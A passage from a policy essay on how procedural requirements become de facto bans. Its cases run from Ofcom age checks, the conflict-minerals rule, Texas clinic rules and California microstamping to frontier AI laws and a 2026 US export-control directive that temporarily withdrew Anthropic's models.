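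The checks were cheap, at a median of about 6 pence each. Most of the damage to complying sites came from lost visitors, so the rule mainly lowered V rather than raising C. A site loses the most when it complies and its rivals don't. About 90 per cent of the busiest sites had installed checks, compared with a quarter or fewer of those with the least traffic. Ofcom suggests that small sites may struggle to afford them. Small sites may also expect that the rule won't be enforced against them.

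Ofcom put tracking software on the devices of a panel of 8- to 14-year-olds, which is better than asking children what they did. About 8 per cent visited a pornography site in a month, and nearly nine in ten visits lasted under 30 seconds, often presumably because the child met an age check and left. Five children visited such sites both before and after the deadline. Their visits to Pornhub fell from 122 to eight, but one 14-year-old boy who had previously used only Pornhub then tried 25 sites. With so few children, one can distort the results. In the later round, a single child accounted for more than half of all the time spent on these sites, and Ofcom had to analyse that child's data separately.

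Unlike Wise, Ofcom can often reach its targets. Its investigations had covered 88 sites by July 2026, and 73 per cent of them either added checks or blocked British users. In September Ofcom (2026) fined one provider £730,000, and the site installed checks. Later that month Ofcom (2026) began investigating whether Pornhub's checks were adequate. Even so, the number of top-100 sites with checks has been falling since January 2026, because sites without them have climbed into the list.

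### Chilling effects and why they are hard to measure

The idea of a chilling effect comes from American free-speech law. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer gave the standard account in *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment* (1978). He defined it as what happens when a rule aimed at something else deters people from speech that the law protects. Courts make mistakes, and defending a case costs money even for the winner. A newspaper may therefore drop a true story about a politician because it might fail to prove it in a libel trial. Schauer concluded that if silencing lawful speech is worse than letting some unlawful speech through, the rule should leave speakers a margin of safety.

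The same fear affects products, as when Google disabled a camera feature in Illinois "as a precaution". But Schauer's conclusion does not automatically apply to them. Anyone who wants a margin of safety for doorbells or chemicals has to show that losing lawful products is worse than allowing some harmful ones.

Measuring the effect is difficult because a regulator usually sees only one number:

fall in recorded activity = unlawful activity stopped + activity moved out of sight + lawful activity abandoned

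Articles that newspapers never ran and apps that developers never launched leave no record, which is one reason the app exits after the GDPR are hard to interpret. Chilling effects are easier to study where lawful behaviour is recorded. Jonathon Penney (2016) found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell by about a fifth after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance, although reading them remained legal. All members of the American browsing panel were adults, so the 10 hours in every 100 that disappeared were also lawful viewing that the laws were not meant to stop. Some of those people may have feared handing over their identification, while others found the site closed.

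Asking people what they gave up is less reliable. In a survey by the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a British child-protection charity, 47 per cent of adults who watch pornography said they had cut down since the age checks began, but people can easily say this without having done it. Firms have a stronger reason to exaggerate, because predicting ruin may get a rule weakened. Forecasts are most useful when somebody checks them later, and one American disclosure rule makes that possible.

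### The conflict-minerals rule

Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in July 2010, deals with armed groups in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo that got money from mines. Companies that report to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must find out whether the tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold in their products came from Congo or its neighbours. If any of it might have, they must describe how they tried to trace it. The law doesn't forbid anyone to buy Congolese minerals.

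Buyers left before any report was due. The SEC did not finish its conflict minerals disclosure rule until August 2012, and the first reports arrived in mid-2014. But from April 2011, a scheme run by electronics companies asked smelters to show that their ore had not funded armed groups. Hardly any mine in North and South Kivu, in eastern Congo, could show this, because nobody had yet set up a system there for tagging sacks of ore. Large smelters stopped buying untagged ore, and they lost little by doing so because Congo produced only a few per cent of the world's tin. The miners, who dug by hand, had few other buyers, so the disclosure duty came close to a de facto ban for them, although it did not apply to them.

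Some trade continued by relabelling. United Nations investigators reported that smugglers carried Congolese ore into Rwanda, where dealers sold them Rwandan tags.

Three studies estimate what the withdrawal did to people near the mines:

| Study | Comparison | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Parker, Foltz and Elsea (2016) | Children born near the affected mines and elsewhere, before and after the law | Infant deaths up by at least 143%, from about 60 to 146 per 1,000 births |
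| Parker and Vadheim (2017) | Districts with and without tin, tantalum and tungsten mines, before and after | More looting of civilians; battles shifted towards gold-mining areas |
| Stoop, Verpoorten and van der Windt (2018) | A similar comparison, extended to 2015 | Battles up 44%, looting up 51%, violence against civilians up 28% in a district with an average number of mines |

Parker and Vadheim attribute the looting to the militias' incentives. An armed group that taxes a tin mine every week has a reason to keep the miners safe and working. When the buyers left, the militias lost that tax revenue, and robbing villages paid better. The rule also covered gold but had little effect on it, because a smuggler can carry a valuable amount in a pocket.

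Defenders of the law blame other events. Congo's president banned small-scale mining in the eastern provinces from September 2010 to March 2011, around the time the law passed, and the M23 rebellion broke out in 2012. They also point to field surveys that found that about four in five tin, tantalum and tungsten miners worked without interference from armed groups by 2016. That is a real gain, but we would also expect it if the militias had moved to gold.

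The timing problem is serious for the infant-death estimate, which rests on a modest number of births near the mines. It matters less for the finding that conflict persisted, because the study by Stoop and colleagues continues for years beyond the president's ban. But all three depend on the same short period of upheaval, so they are not fully independent. In 2024 GAO found no evidence that the rule had reduced violence, and it linked the rule to a spread of violence around small gold mines.

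The industry's cost forecast was too high. The National Association of Manufacturers, which later sued over the rule, predicted costs of $9 billion to $16 billion, and the SEC predicted $3 billion to $4 billion. Companies actually spent about $700 million, according to a survey after the first filings. The total was lower partly because only about 1,300 companies filed, when the SEC had expected some 6,000. If all 6,000 had filed at the same average cost, the total would have been a little over $3 billion, close to the SEC's figure and far below the manufacturers'. Even after this spending, GAO estimated that about two-thirds of the companies that filed could not tell whether their minerals came from the region.

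### A checklist of evidence

Before the rule starts:

- Measure the activity itself, from a source that the rule will not change. Filings and licences cover only those who comply.
- Start well before the announcement, since smelters left Congo three years before the first report.
- Record the market share of suppliers whom the regulator will struggle to reach.
- Ask firms to put their predictions in writing, including the costs they expect and the products they would drop.

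For comparison:

- Use places without the rule where the activity followed the same course beforehand, and check that they are really untouched. Researchers at Georgia Tech found age-check software on more than 500 websites in New York, which has no such law.
- Track a close substitute that the rule misses or barely touches, as gold was for tin.
- Follow people whom the rule was never meant to stop, such as adults under an age-check law. Losses among them are the best available measure of chilling.
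- If the rule starts everywhere at once, follow the same people before and after, and find a similar country that has no such rule.

Afterwards, several signs together separate the possible outcomes:

| What to look at | Activity stopped | Activity moved | Lawful activity chilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total, including unlawful suppliers | Falls about as much as the regulated part | Falls much less than the regulated part | Falls |
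| Suppliers outside the rule | Little growth | Growth from the week the rule starts | Little growth |
| Tools for getting round it, such as VPNs or borrowed tags | Little change | Sharp rise | Little change |
| Who has left | Mostly those the rule targeted | Few people, though many have changed supplier | People and firms already within the law |
| The harm the rule targeted | Falls | Persists, or turns up somewhere else | Hardly changes |

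## Judge whether a ban made by procedure is legitimate

Even if a procedural requirement causes little evasion and doesn't discourage lawful activity, people can object to the way lawmakers made it. The drafters of the 1937 marihuana tax could have asked Congress for a prohibition, but they asked for a tax with a required order form instead. Whether this is a fair way to stop an activity depends partly on what lawmakers told the public and partly on whether anyone could meet the condition they set.

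### Impossible duties, hidden votes and silent officials

The legal philosopher Lon Fuller gave the classic objection to impossible duties in *The Morality of Law* (1964). He listed eight ways a ruler can fail to make law at all, including keeping the rules secret, making rules that contradict each other, and demanding what nobody can do. Law is meant to guide people who can choose how to act, and a command that nobody can follow can't guide them. Fuller also considered a well-meaning lawmaker who sets an impossible standard to make people try harder, as a good teacher asks pupils for more than they can manage. The teacher can praise a pupil who falls short, but an official must either punish someone who did his best or ignore the violation. If officials keep ignoring violations, people lose respect for the law.

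The natural reply is that a procedural requirement is conditional. Illinois lets Ring either get couriers' signatures or leave their faces unmeasured, and Ring can easily do the latter. Fuller himself reasoned similarly about strict liability, under which a firm that uses explosives pays for any damage, however careful it was. He did not think this commanded the impossible, because it only added a cost to blasting.

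So Fuller's objection applies fully only to people who cannot stop the regulated activity. In 1931 California's high court excused an irrigation district from building drainage works that would have ruined it, because the court did not believe legislators had meant the district to destroy itself. Unlike a company that can withdraw a product, the district could not leave its land. For everyone else, Fuller's remaining complaint is about candour. His eight ways that law can fail also include a gap between the published rule and the rule officials apply, such as the gap between the Marihuana Tax Act and the Treasury's regulations.

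Hidden bans also make it harder for voters to hold lawmakers to account. A legislator who votes to forbid a product has to answer to the people who wanted it, but one who votes to require a permit can take credit for safety. If no permits are issued, voters blame the agency or the firms that failed to qualify. David Schoenbrod, an American law professor, made this argument about delegation to agencies in *Power without Responsibility* (1993). It applies well to the clause on edited embryos, because members of Congress vote on that clause inside a spending bill and hardly ever on its own.

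This argument is weaker when lawmakers admit the effect, as the Senate committee did in 1937. It also barely applies to accidental bans, since nobody concealed anything. It is strongest when legislators knew that nobody could qualify and still described the rule as a safeguard.

A ban made by procedure can also give officials too much discretion. An official who enforces an open ban has to prove that someone broke it, whereas one who runs an approval system can stop an activity by leaving an application unread, without giving reasons. If the standard is vague, the official can also favour some applicants over others. New York used to license people to carry handguns only if they convinced an official that they had a special need, a system the US Supreme Court struck down in 2022. According to Bloomberg Law's *Court Rejects California Law Requiring Ammo Background Check*, a footnote in the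 ruling accepted "shall issue" licensing as long as it isn't abusive. Under such licensing, officials must give a permit to anyone who meets the listed conditions.

Much of the discretion therefore comes from the drafting, and legislators can remove it by listing conditions and setting a deadline. Open bans also leave discretion, because officials choose whom to prosecute. But the swings in EPA's clearance of new chemicals under an unchanged statute suggest that approval systems leave more.

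### Evidence, cost and compromise

The best argument for a conditional rule is that evidence can change the outcome without a new vote. Congress banned fruit-flavoured cigarettes openly, so no study can make them legal, but Glas won approval for two fruit-flavoured e-cigarettes with a device lock.

This advantage is real only if somebody can gather the evidence. No result could change the FDA's answer on edited embryos while the budget clause stands. For other products, the useful evidence comes from people using them, which the rule prevents. People who defend a rule as open to evidence should be able to name a result that would satisfy it and someone who could afford to obtain that result. If they can't, they are defending a ban and should explain why the product ought to be banned.

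Conditional rules also put the work of testing a product on those who profit from it. A manufacturer knows its product better than its customers do and can pay for tests out of sales. Without such a rule, the public bears the risk until officials have built a case, as it did with asbestos. But the burden doesn't fall only on those who profit. When the expense drives out a small maker of bottled liquids, its customers lose too, and a large competitor may welcome the result. The argument also doesn't fit an academic or a volunteer who gives software away.

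A conditional rule may also pass where an open ban would fail. Suppose a third of legislators think a technology is dangerous, a third think it is safe, and a third don't know. A ban would fail, and so would a law permitting the technology outright, but "allowed once someone shows that it is safe" might get nearly everyone's vote, because each group expects the evidence to support its view. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has defended agreements like this, in which people agree on a rule without agreeing on the reasons for it. The Illinois biometric law may be an example, since an open ban on face recognition would probably have failed in 2008.

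The compromise is fair only if the condition is genuine. If the drafters knew that nobody could meet it, they won the optimists' votes by misdescribing the rule. The Supreme Court objected to something similar in Leary's case. Both the complaint about hidden votes and the defence based on compromise therefore depend on whether the people who voted for the rule understood what it would do.

### How American judges decide what counts as a ban

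Judges in the United States often strike down a law without weighing the government's reasons if they conclude that it bans a constitutionally protected activity. Blocher (2019), in *Bans*, points out that every law bans something, since even a driving-licence requirement bans driving without a licence. He describes three ways to pick out the bans that matter.

A functional test measures how far the law stops people from doing what the right is meant to protect, taking into account what they may still do. A formal test checks whether the forbidden thing is itself protected, whatever its use. A purposive test checks whether lawmakers had an illegitimate motive. One sign of such a motive is a law that restricts one disfavoured thing and spares similar ones.

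Blocher thinks the functional test suits most cases, and judges have moved towards it. In 1994 the Supreme Court struck down a Missouri town's restrictions on yard signs because residents had no good substitute. In 1984 it had let Los Angeles forbid posters on public property because campaigners had plenty of other ways to reach voters.

All of these tests are hard to apply because they require choosing the whole against which to measure the loss. The FDA's flavour standard removed nearly all flavoured bottled liquids, a smaller share of all e-cigarettes, and a smaller share still of nicotine products. The more narrowly a challenger describes the activity, the more total the ban looks. The same problem arises with time. In a 2002 case about a building moratorium at Lake Tahoe, the Supreme Court refused to look only at the months when owners could not build, because then "every delay would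 become a total ban". For a chemical awaiting EPA review, a sensible measure would be its commercial life. A three-year wait takes 60 per cent of a five-year product's life but only 15 per cent of a twenty-year product's.

Blocher concludes that judges still use their judgment when they label a law a "ban", because they have to define the class of things banned. He would have courts automatically strike down only the rare laws that remove an essential means of exercising a right, and weigh the government's reasons for the rest.

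### The Texas abortion clinics

In a well-known modern case, *Whole Woman's Health v. Hellerstedt* (2016), the U.S. Supreme Court judged procedural rules by their effect. In 2013 Texas required doctors who performed abortions to have the right to admit patients (admitting privileges) at a hospital within 30 miles. It also required clinics to meet the building standards for outpatient surgical centres, though neither rule forbade abortion itself.

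Before the law, Texas had more than 40 licensed clinics, and the number fell by almost half around the time the first requirement took effect. The second requirement would have left seven or eight clinics, each treating 7,500 to 10,000 patients a year, about five times as many as before. Meeting the building standards would have cost most clinics at least $1.5 million. The number of women of reproductive age living more than 200 miles from a clinic had already risen from 10,000 to 290,000.

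The safety record of the clinic in El Paso was part of what stopped its doctors from meeting the privileges requirement. Hospitals often give privileges only to doctors who admit a minimum number of patients, and abortion was so safe that doctors who performed it hardly ever admitted anyone. The clinic had performed more than 17,000 abortions in ten years without sending one patient to hospital in an emergency.

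The Court struck down both requirements by five votes to three. A 1992 precedent barred states from placing an "undue burden" on abortion, so the majority weighed the obstacles the requirements created against their medical benefits, and found almost no benefits. It also noted that Texas had exempted or excused nearly two-thirds of its other surgical centres from some or all of the standards. Such evidence would be relevant under a purposive test, though the Court did not need to decide what legislators had intended. In dissent, Justice Alito objected that some clinics had closed for other reasons, such as lost state funding.

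The ruling's legal basis lasted six years, until the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022) that the Constitution does not protect abortion. That decision also ended the undue-burden test. Abortion laws now face "the same standard of review as other health and safety measures", which is lenient. A law like the Texas one would probably survive in federal court today, but the state no longer needs it because an almost complete open ban took effect there within weeks of *Dobbs*.

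American judges therefore measure a rule's effect to protect a right, and the measurement has little legal use when no right is at stake. Nobody has a constitutional right to sell a doorbell that recognises faces, for example. Companies that sell such products have to argue that the agency exceeded its powers or skipped a consultation, as the e-cigarette makers did.

### A pistol that nobody made

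California dealers may sell only handgun models on an official roster. In 2007 the legislature required new semiautomatic models to have microstamping, which imprints the gun's make, model and serial number on each cartridge case it fires. Police could then trace a case found at a crime scene. The requirement was to take effect once the state's Department of Justice certified that patents did not restrict the technology, which it did in May 2013.

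No company made such a pistol. The Duke Center for Firearms Law's *Federal Judge Strikes Down California Law Requiring Certain Safety Features for Handguns* (2023) reports that the state had added 32 semiautomatic pistols to the roster under the earlier safety rules, and none in the ten years after the certificate. Older models stayed on sale.

The gun industry's trade association sued, relying on a maxim in the state's Civil Code of 1872, "The law never requires impossibilities." In *National Shooting Sports Foundation, Inc. v. State of California* (2018), the California Supreme Court assumed that compliance was impossible and still ruled for the state. It held that the maxim helps judges interpret a statute, for example by excusing someone who could not have met a filing deadline, but does not let them strike the statute down. The court left open challenges to the statute's constitutionality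 and to the certificate.

The state's lawyers had argued that legislators often pass laws to force an industry to innovate, as KPBS (2018) reported. Thirteen environmental law professors supported them, according to Legal Planet's *Environmental Law Professors File Amicus Brief in Defense of Technology-Forcing* (2017). Congress passed such a law in 1970, when it told carmakers to cut the main exhaust pollutants by about 90 per cent within a few years, before anyone had the equipment to do it. Officials had to postpone the full standard, but most 1975 models had catalytic converters.

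The comparison leaves out that a carmaker without a converter would soon have had nothing to sell. Gunmakers could keep selling their old models in California, so they had little to gain by solving the problem. A demand for technology that doesn't yet exist is easier to defend when companies that fail to develop it can't keep selling their existing products either.

The challenge based on the maxim had failed, but the constitutional challenge succeeded. In March 2023 a federal judge blocked the microstamping requirement under the Second Amendment, which protects the right to bear arms. Duke's commentator thought the judge was right about microstamping and compared the rule to a prohibitive tax. In 2016 another federal court had struck down a $1,000 tax on handguns in the Northern Mariana Islands, a US territory, which came to 667 per cent of the price of the cheapest ones.

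An appeal is pending, but California's handgun roster is growing again. In September 2026 the state added 25 models in one day, according to CRPA's *New Handguns Added to California Roster Pursuant to Boland v. Bonta* (2026). CRPA, the gun owners' group behind the lawsuit, attributes the additions solely to the injunction, although the legislature had also repealed the 2007 clause.

### Equivalent measures in EU law

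Judges in the European Union mostly avoid arguing over what counts as a ban, because Article 34 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids both limits on imports between member states and "all measures having equivalent effect". In the 1974 Dassonville case, traders bought Scotch whisky in France and took it to Belgium, which required a British certificate of origin. A direct importer could get one easily, but someone who bought the whisky in France could hardly get one. The Court of Justice held that any trading rule capable of hindering trade between member states, even indirectly or potentially, is an equivalent measure.

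Almost any product rule meets that definition, so the dispute is about whether the state has a good enough reason for the rule and whether a milder one would do. In 1979 Germany defended a minimum alcohol content for fruit liqueurs that kept out Cassis de Dijon, a French blackcurrant liqueur. The court ruled that a label stating the alcohol content would inform buyers well enough. It later exempted most rules about how shops sell goods, because traders were challenging nearly everything.

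A requirement for prior approval can pass this test. In cases about foods with added vitamins, the court accepted that a country may require approval first, provided that companies can apply easily, get an answer within a reasonable time and challenge a refusal in court. France lost one of these cases in 2004 because its procedure did not meet these conditions. The European approach requires judges to weigh more factors, but it lets them rule against a bad procedure without first deciding whether it amounts to a ban.

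### Permission to publish software or model weights

American judges are most suspicious of prior approval when people need it in order to speak. A prior restraint is a government order or licensing rule that stops a communication before it happens. A censor who reviews speech in advance can block things that no jury would have punished, and the public never learns what was blocked.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, apply this doctrine to AI. Both work at organisations concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, and they want restrictions that will survive in court. They distinguish licensing systems from orders against particular publications, which courts almost never allow. In 1971 the government failed to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because it could not show that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable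 damage. In 1979 a judge barred a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material. Mark and Scher expect courts to apply the same standard, which is nearly impossible to meet, to a rule that made AI research secret.

A system that requires approval before a developer releases a model is easier to defend. If the release counts as speech, Mark and Scher think the system needs four safeguards:

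- clear standards for approving or refusing
- a prompt decision
- review by a court
- a burden on the government to justify a refusal

The last of these requirements reverses the burden of proof used in drug approval. Judges don't apply these requirements to permits that have nothing to do with the content of speech, such as those for large gatherings in a park.

Much therefore depends on whether releasing a model is speech. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, needed an export licence to publish an encryption program. A federal appeals court ruled for him in 1999 because programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. Mark and Scher infer that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms engineers write to train a model, but probably not the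 weights, the trained numbers inside the model, because weights instruct a machine and nobody reads them to learn what their author thinks.

That distinction is open to several objections. Language models produce language, so limiting what a model can do may also limit what people can say with it. Listeners have rights too, and the Supreme Court has protected Americans' right to receive foreign propaganda by mail. Safety tests examine text, so a judge might treat a test for dangerous answers as a rule about content, which must meet a much stricter standard. Researchers also study weights to learn how a model works, which weakens the comparison with unreadable machine code.

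But courts have repeatedly upheld limits on what software does, including limits on programs that break copy protection and files for making untraceable guns. In 2010 the Supreme Court let Congress forbid lawyers to train designated terrorist groups in peaceful dispute resolution, even without proof that an attack was near. That decision could support a rule aimed at a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon, but a rule aimed at the vaguer risk of losing control of a model would be harder to defend.

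Mark and Scher advise legislators to assume that the First Amendment applies, since the Supreme Court has not decided the point. This seems prudent, especially for open-weight models, because Bernstein's case seems much closer to that of a person who posts weights for anyone to download than to that of a company that sells access to a model on its own computers.

### Six questions for any rule

Lawmakers can answer most of these objections in the text of the rule, and readers can check whether they have by asking six questions. California's microstamping law is a good example to apply them to because the legislature wrote it twice. The California Department of Justice's *Senate Bill (SB) 452 Microstamping* describes the version passed in 2023.

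| Question | 2007 law | 2023 law |
|---|---|---|
| Did lawmakers state the aim? | Tracing cartridge cases, yes; a halt to new models, no | Yes, with an open warning that pistols without the feature will be off sale |
| Can people meet the standard? | Nobody had to check, since the certificate covered only patents | The duty starts only if the department finds that the parts work (it did in July 2025) and that they are available |
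| Who decides? | The department | The department, with tests by a certified laboratory |
| By when? | No deadline; the certificate came three years late | A date for each step, ending in July 2027; the duty starts in January 2028 at the earliest |
| What appeal is there? | A court petition against the certificate, which the industry did not bring | Court petitions against the findings |
| When does the rule expire? | No date | No date |

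The 2023 version is much better on the second and fourth questions. If the department never makes its findings, dealers may carry on as before, so the department's inaction no longer acts as a ban. One weakness is that the department must fund producers of the stamping parts and then judge whether those parts are available at reasonable prices.

The missing expiry date matters more than it did in 2007. The new duty covers every semiautomatic pistol made or delivered to a dealer from 2028, including models that have been on the roster for decades. Gunmakers had no reason to adopt the technology before, and this gives them one. But if the only supplier of the parts closed in 2030, dealers could not lawfully sell any new semiautomatic pistols until the legislature changed the law.

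## Test the existing frontier AI rules

California's microstamping duty kept new pistols off the state's market without forbidding them. Legislators have so far passed nothing that harsh for frontier AI models, which are general-purpose models at or near the most capable of their day. Most of the duties they have enacted concern what developers must publish. But the US federal government used an export-control letter to make one company withdraw a frontier model, ten days after President Trump signed an order disclaiming any licensing requirement.

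### Three state laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties apply to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* describes these duties. A large developer must publish how it applies national and international standards. Before it releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a report on the model's capabilities, intended uses, limits and risk assessment results. The developer has 15 days to report a safety incident to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who warn the attorney general of a serious danger.

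New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a critical incident. The state has already opened registration for developers (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it will require an annual independent audit, making Illinois the first state to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

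The laws resemble each other because their drafters worked from the same few ideas. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary codes. All nine call on developers to write and publish a safety plan, and to assess and reduce their models' risks. Most stricter proposals failed. California's governor vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Legislators in California and New York removed compulsory outside testing from their bills before they became law.

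None of the three laws comes close to a ban. A developer can do nearly everything they require with its own staff. It needs no consent from users or authors, and no official has to approve a release, so a model stays on sale even if the emergency office never opens a report. A developer may release a model that did badly in the developer's own risk assessment, provided it publishes the results. The cost is also low for large companies, because twenty leading AI firms had already promised to do much the same at a summit in Seoul in 2024.

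The Illinois audit could prove harder to meet because it depends on outside auditors. If only two or three firms are qualified to audit a frontier developer in 2028, they could charge a great deal or run late. But a yearly audit does not hold up any particular release.

### The European duties

The EU's AI Act covers more models and requires more of their makers. Since August 2025, companies offering a general-purpose model have had to document it, inform the businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of open-weight models are exempt from some of this paperwork. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also notify the European Commission, test the models, including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour, reduce the risks they find, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic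 risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure.

The Commission can also designate smaller models, which matters because computing power is only a rough guide to danger. If developers learn to train equally capable models with fewer operations, those models will fall below a fixed threshold like California's. The EU rules also cover more kinds of harm. CSIS notes that the American laws cover disasters that kill dozens of people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, while the European duties extend to large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

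Developers do not need approval to release a model in the EU, but since August 2026 the Commission has been able to order them to restrict or withdraw one. The AI Act is the only one of these four laws that clearly lets officials take a frontier model off the market, though they would have to give reasons and defend the order in court.

### Fines compared with revenue

California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation. New York's limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The New York law applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so the maximum fine for a first violation is less than 0.2 per cent of a company's annual revenue. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, it is 0.005 per cent.

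The EU's maximum fine for providers of general-purpose AI models is 3 per cent of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue would risk a fine of up to $600 million, or about eleven days' revenue.

Fines this small cannot turn the American laws into bans, because L is negligible in V − C − pL, but they may also be too small to make developers comply. Suppose a new model will earn $10 million a day and its risk report is a week late. A developer that released the model without waiting for the report would gain $70 million and risk a fine of $1 million, or perhaps a few million if the state counted several violations. Illinois's biometric law has the opposite problem.

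### Whether disclosure is enough

The Stanford Law School article argues that California's law is too weak for a technology that the statute treats as potentially catastrophic. A company has to describe its practices but not prove that they work. The law sets no required tests or minimum standard for models, and injured people cannot sue under it, so enforcement depends on an attorney general with hundreds of other priorities. The article compares the law with financial disclosure, which did not prevent the 2008 crash, and with nutrition labels, which have not ended obesity.

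Those comparisons set a high standard, because a law can help without solving the whole problem. Proposition 65's warnings led many manufacturers to remove listed chemicals. But SB 53 has no private enforcers to look for violations, and a business that wants the most capable model may not care what the safety report contains.

SB 53 is also stricter than its critics sometimes acknowledge. A developer that breaks its own published safety framework violates the law, so a careful lawyer would advise it to promise little. The developer can change the framework, but it must publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

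A better defence of disclosure is that nobody has yet agreed on the test that a safe model would pass. If legislators had written a pass mark into law in 2025, it would probably have been either trivial or impossible to meet, and an impossible one would have been a de facto ban. Officials can use published frameworks and incident reports to learn which tests are worth requiring. This works only if somebody in government reads the reports and can act on them, and the American laws do little to guarantee either. Disclosure rules could also get through legislatures. CSIS observes that the most burdensome state proposals failed, while the ones that copied existing industry practice became law.

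### From a voluntary review to an export ban

The federal government took a different route, which began after Anthropic limited access to its Mythos model in April 2026. Mythos could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help. By early May, the White House was preparing to act as a gatekeeper for the most powerful models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, described a process that would release future models only after they had "been proven safe".

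Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which Trump signed on 2 June, was much milder. It gave officials 60 days to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities and to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models counted as covered. Section 3(c) stated that nothing in the section authorised a mandatory licence or permit for releasing AI models.

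Two details of the text became important. First, the 30 days cover only the time before a developer gives the model to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. The order sets no limit on how long the partners may have the model before the public gets it. Second, section 3(c) limits only what section 3 authorises. Another clause preserves every power that agencies already had under other laws, including export controls.

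The US government used these rules on 12 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says a directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. ordering the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from Mythos 5 and Fable 5, whether they were inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, a version for general use. Dean Ball, a former Trump official, said in The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* that there was about 90 minutes' notice.

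The directive did not forbid Americans to use the models, but Anthropic had no quick way to tell American users from foreign ones, so it shut off both models for everybody. Ring faced a similar difficulty with passers-by in Illinois. For nearly three weeks, the export control was a de facto ban for American customers.

Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the danger. It understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and found a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also detect. The government has not published its account, so outsiders can't check Anthropic's. The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive had raised security concerns with the Treasury secretary.

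The government lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June it let Anthropic share Mythos 5 with more than 100 approved companies. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 after Anthropic made security commitments, and Fable 5 began to return the next day, as The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports.

### OpenAI's limited launch and the unpublished framework

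OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. At the government's request, it instead gave the model to about 20 partners the government had approved. OpenAI said in its announcement that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default".

Commerce Department testers then examined the model while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (Axios, 2026) reported that the administration gave OpenAI a green light on 7 July and that the company set the public launch for 9 July, 13 days after the original date. A White House official disputed the wording, saying "No such permission is required or granted". Ten days later, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration was still dictating which companies could use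 new models from both developers.

Officials finished the voluntary framework by 1 August and decided not to publish it. One told Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) that they had no need to broadcast a document merely because it was unclassified. On 4 August they went through it with invited companies, and people briefed on the meetings described it to reporters. By these accounts, in Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework:

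- covers closed models that are state of the art and pose national security risks, without a clear definition of either
- has several officials, rather than one agency, carry out the review
- keeps the model in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who uses it
- limits the developer's own employees' access during the 30 days

In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026) notes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that most smaller and open-source developers had been left out of the preview. The text was still secret on 13 October, when the think-tank writer Adam Conner (2026) returned to the subject in *The Many Open Questions*.

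Developers have kept releasing models, and since the summer Anthropic and OpenAI have both begun selling stronger ones to the public, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. One former Commerce Department official had called the June measures "an almost complete moratorium" on new releases, but they work more like prior approval with short, unpredictable delays.

### Why a developer would volunteer

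A simple comparison explains how a voluntary step can become a condition. Suppose that review delays a launch by D days, and that a developer who skips it runs a risk q of a forced shutdown lasting S days. If the model earns about the same amount each day, the developer does better to submit when

qS > D

Ball, quoted by Willison (2026), points out that a developer recovers much of a model's cost in the first few months, before competitors catch up. Assuming that period lasts 120 days, a developer facing a full 30-day review would submit if it saw more than a 25 per cent chance of losing the whole period by not submitting. With a 13-day delay like OpenAI's, the threshold would be about 11 per cent.

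If the developer knew a shutdown would last only 19 days, as Fable's did, a 30-day review would never be worth it, even if a shutdown were certain. So the threat depends on shutdowns having no time limit. On 12 June, nobody could have told Anthropic whether it would wait three weeks or a year. The calculation also leaves out permanently lost customers and other ways an administration can hurt a company.

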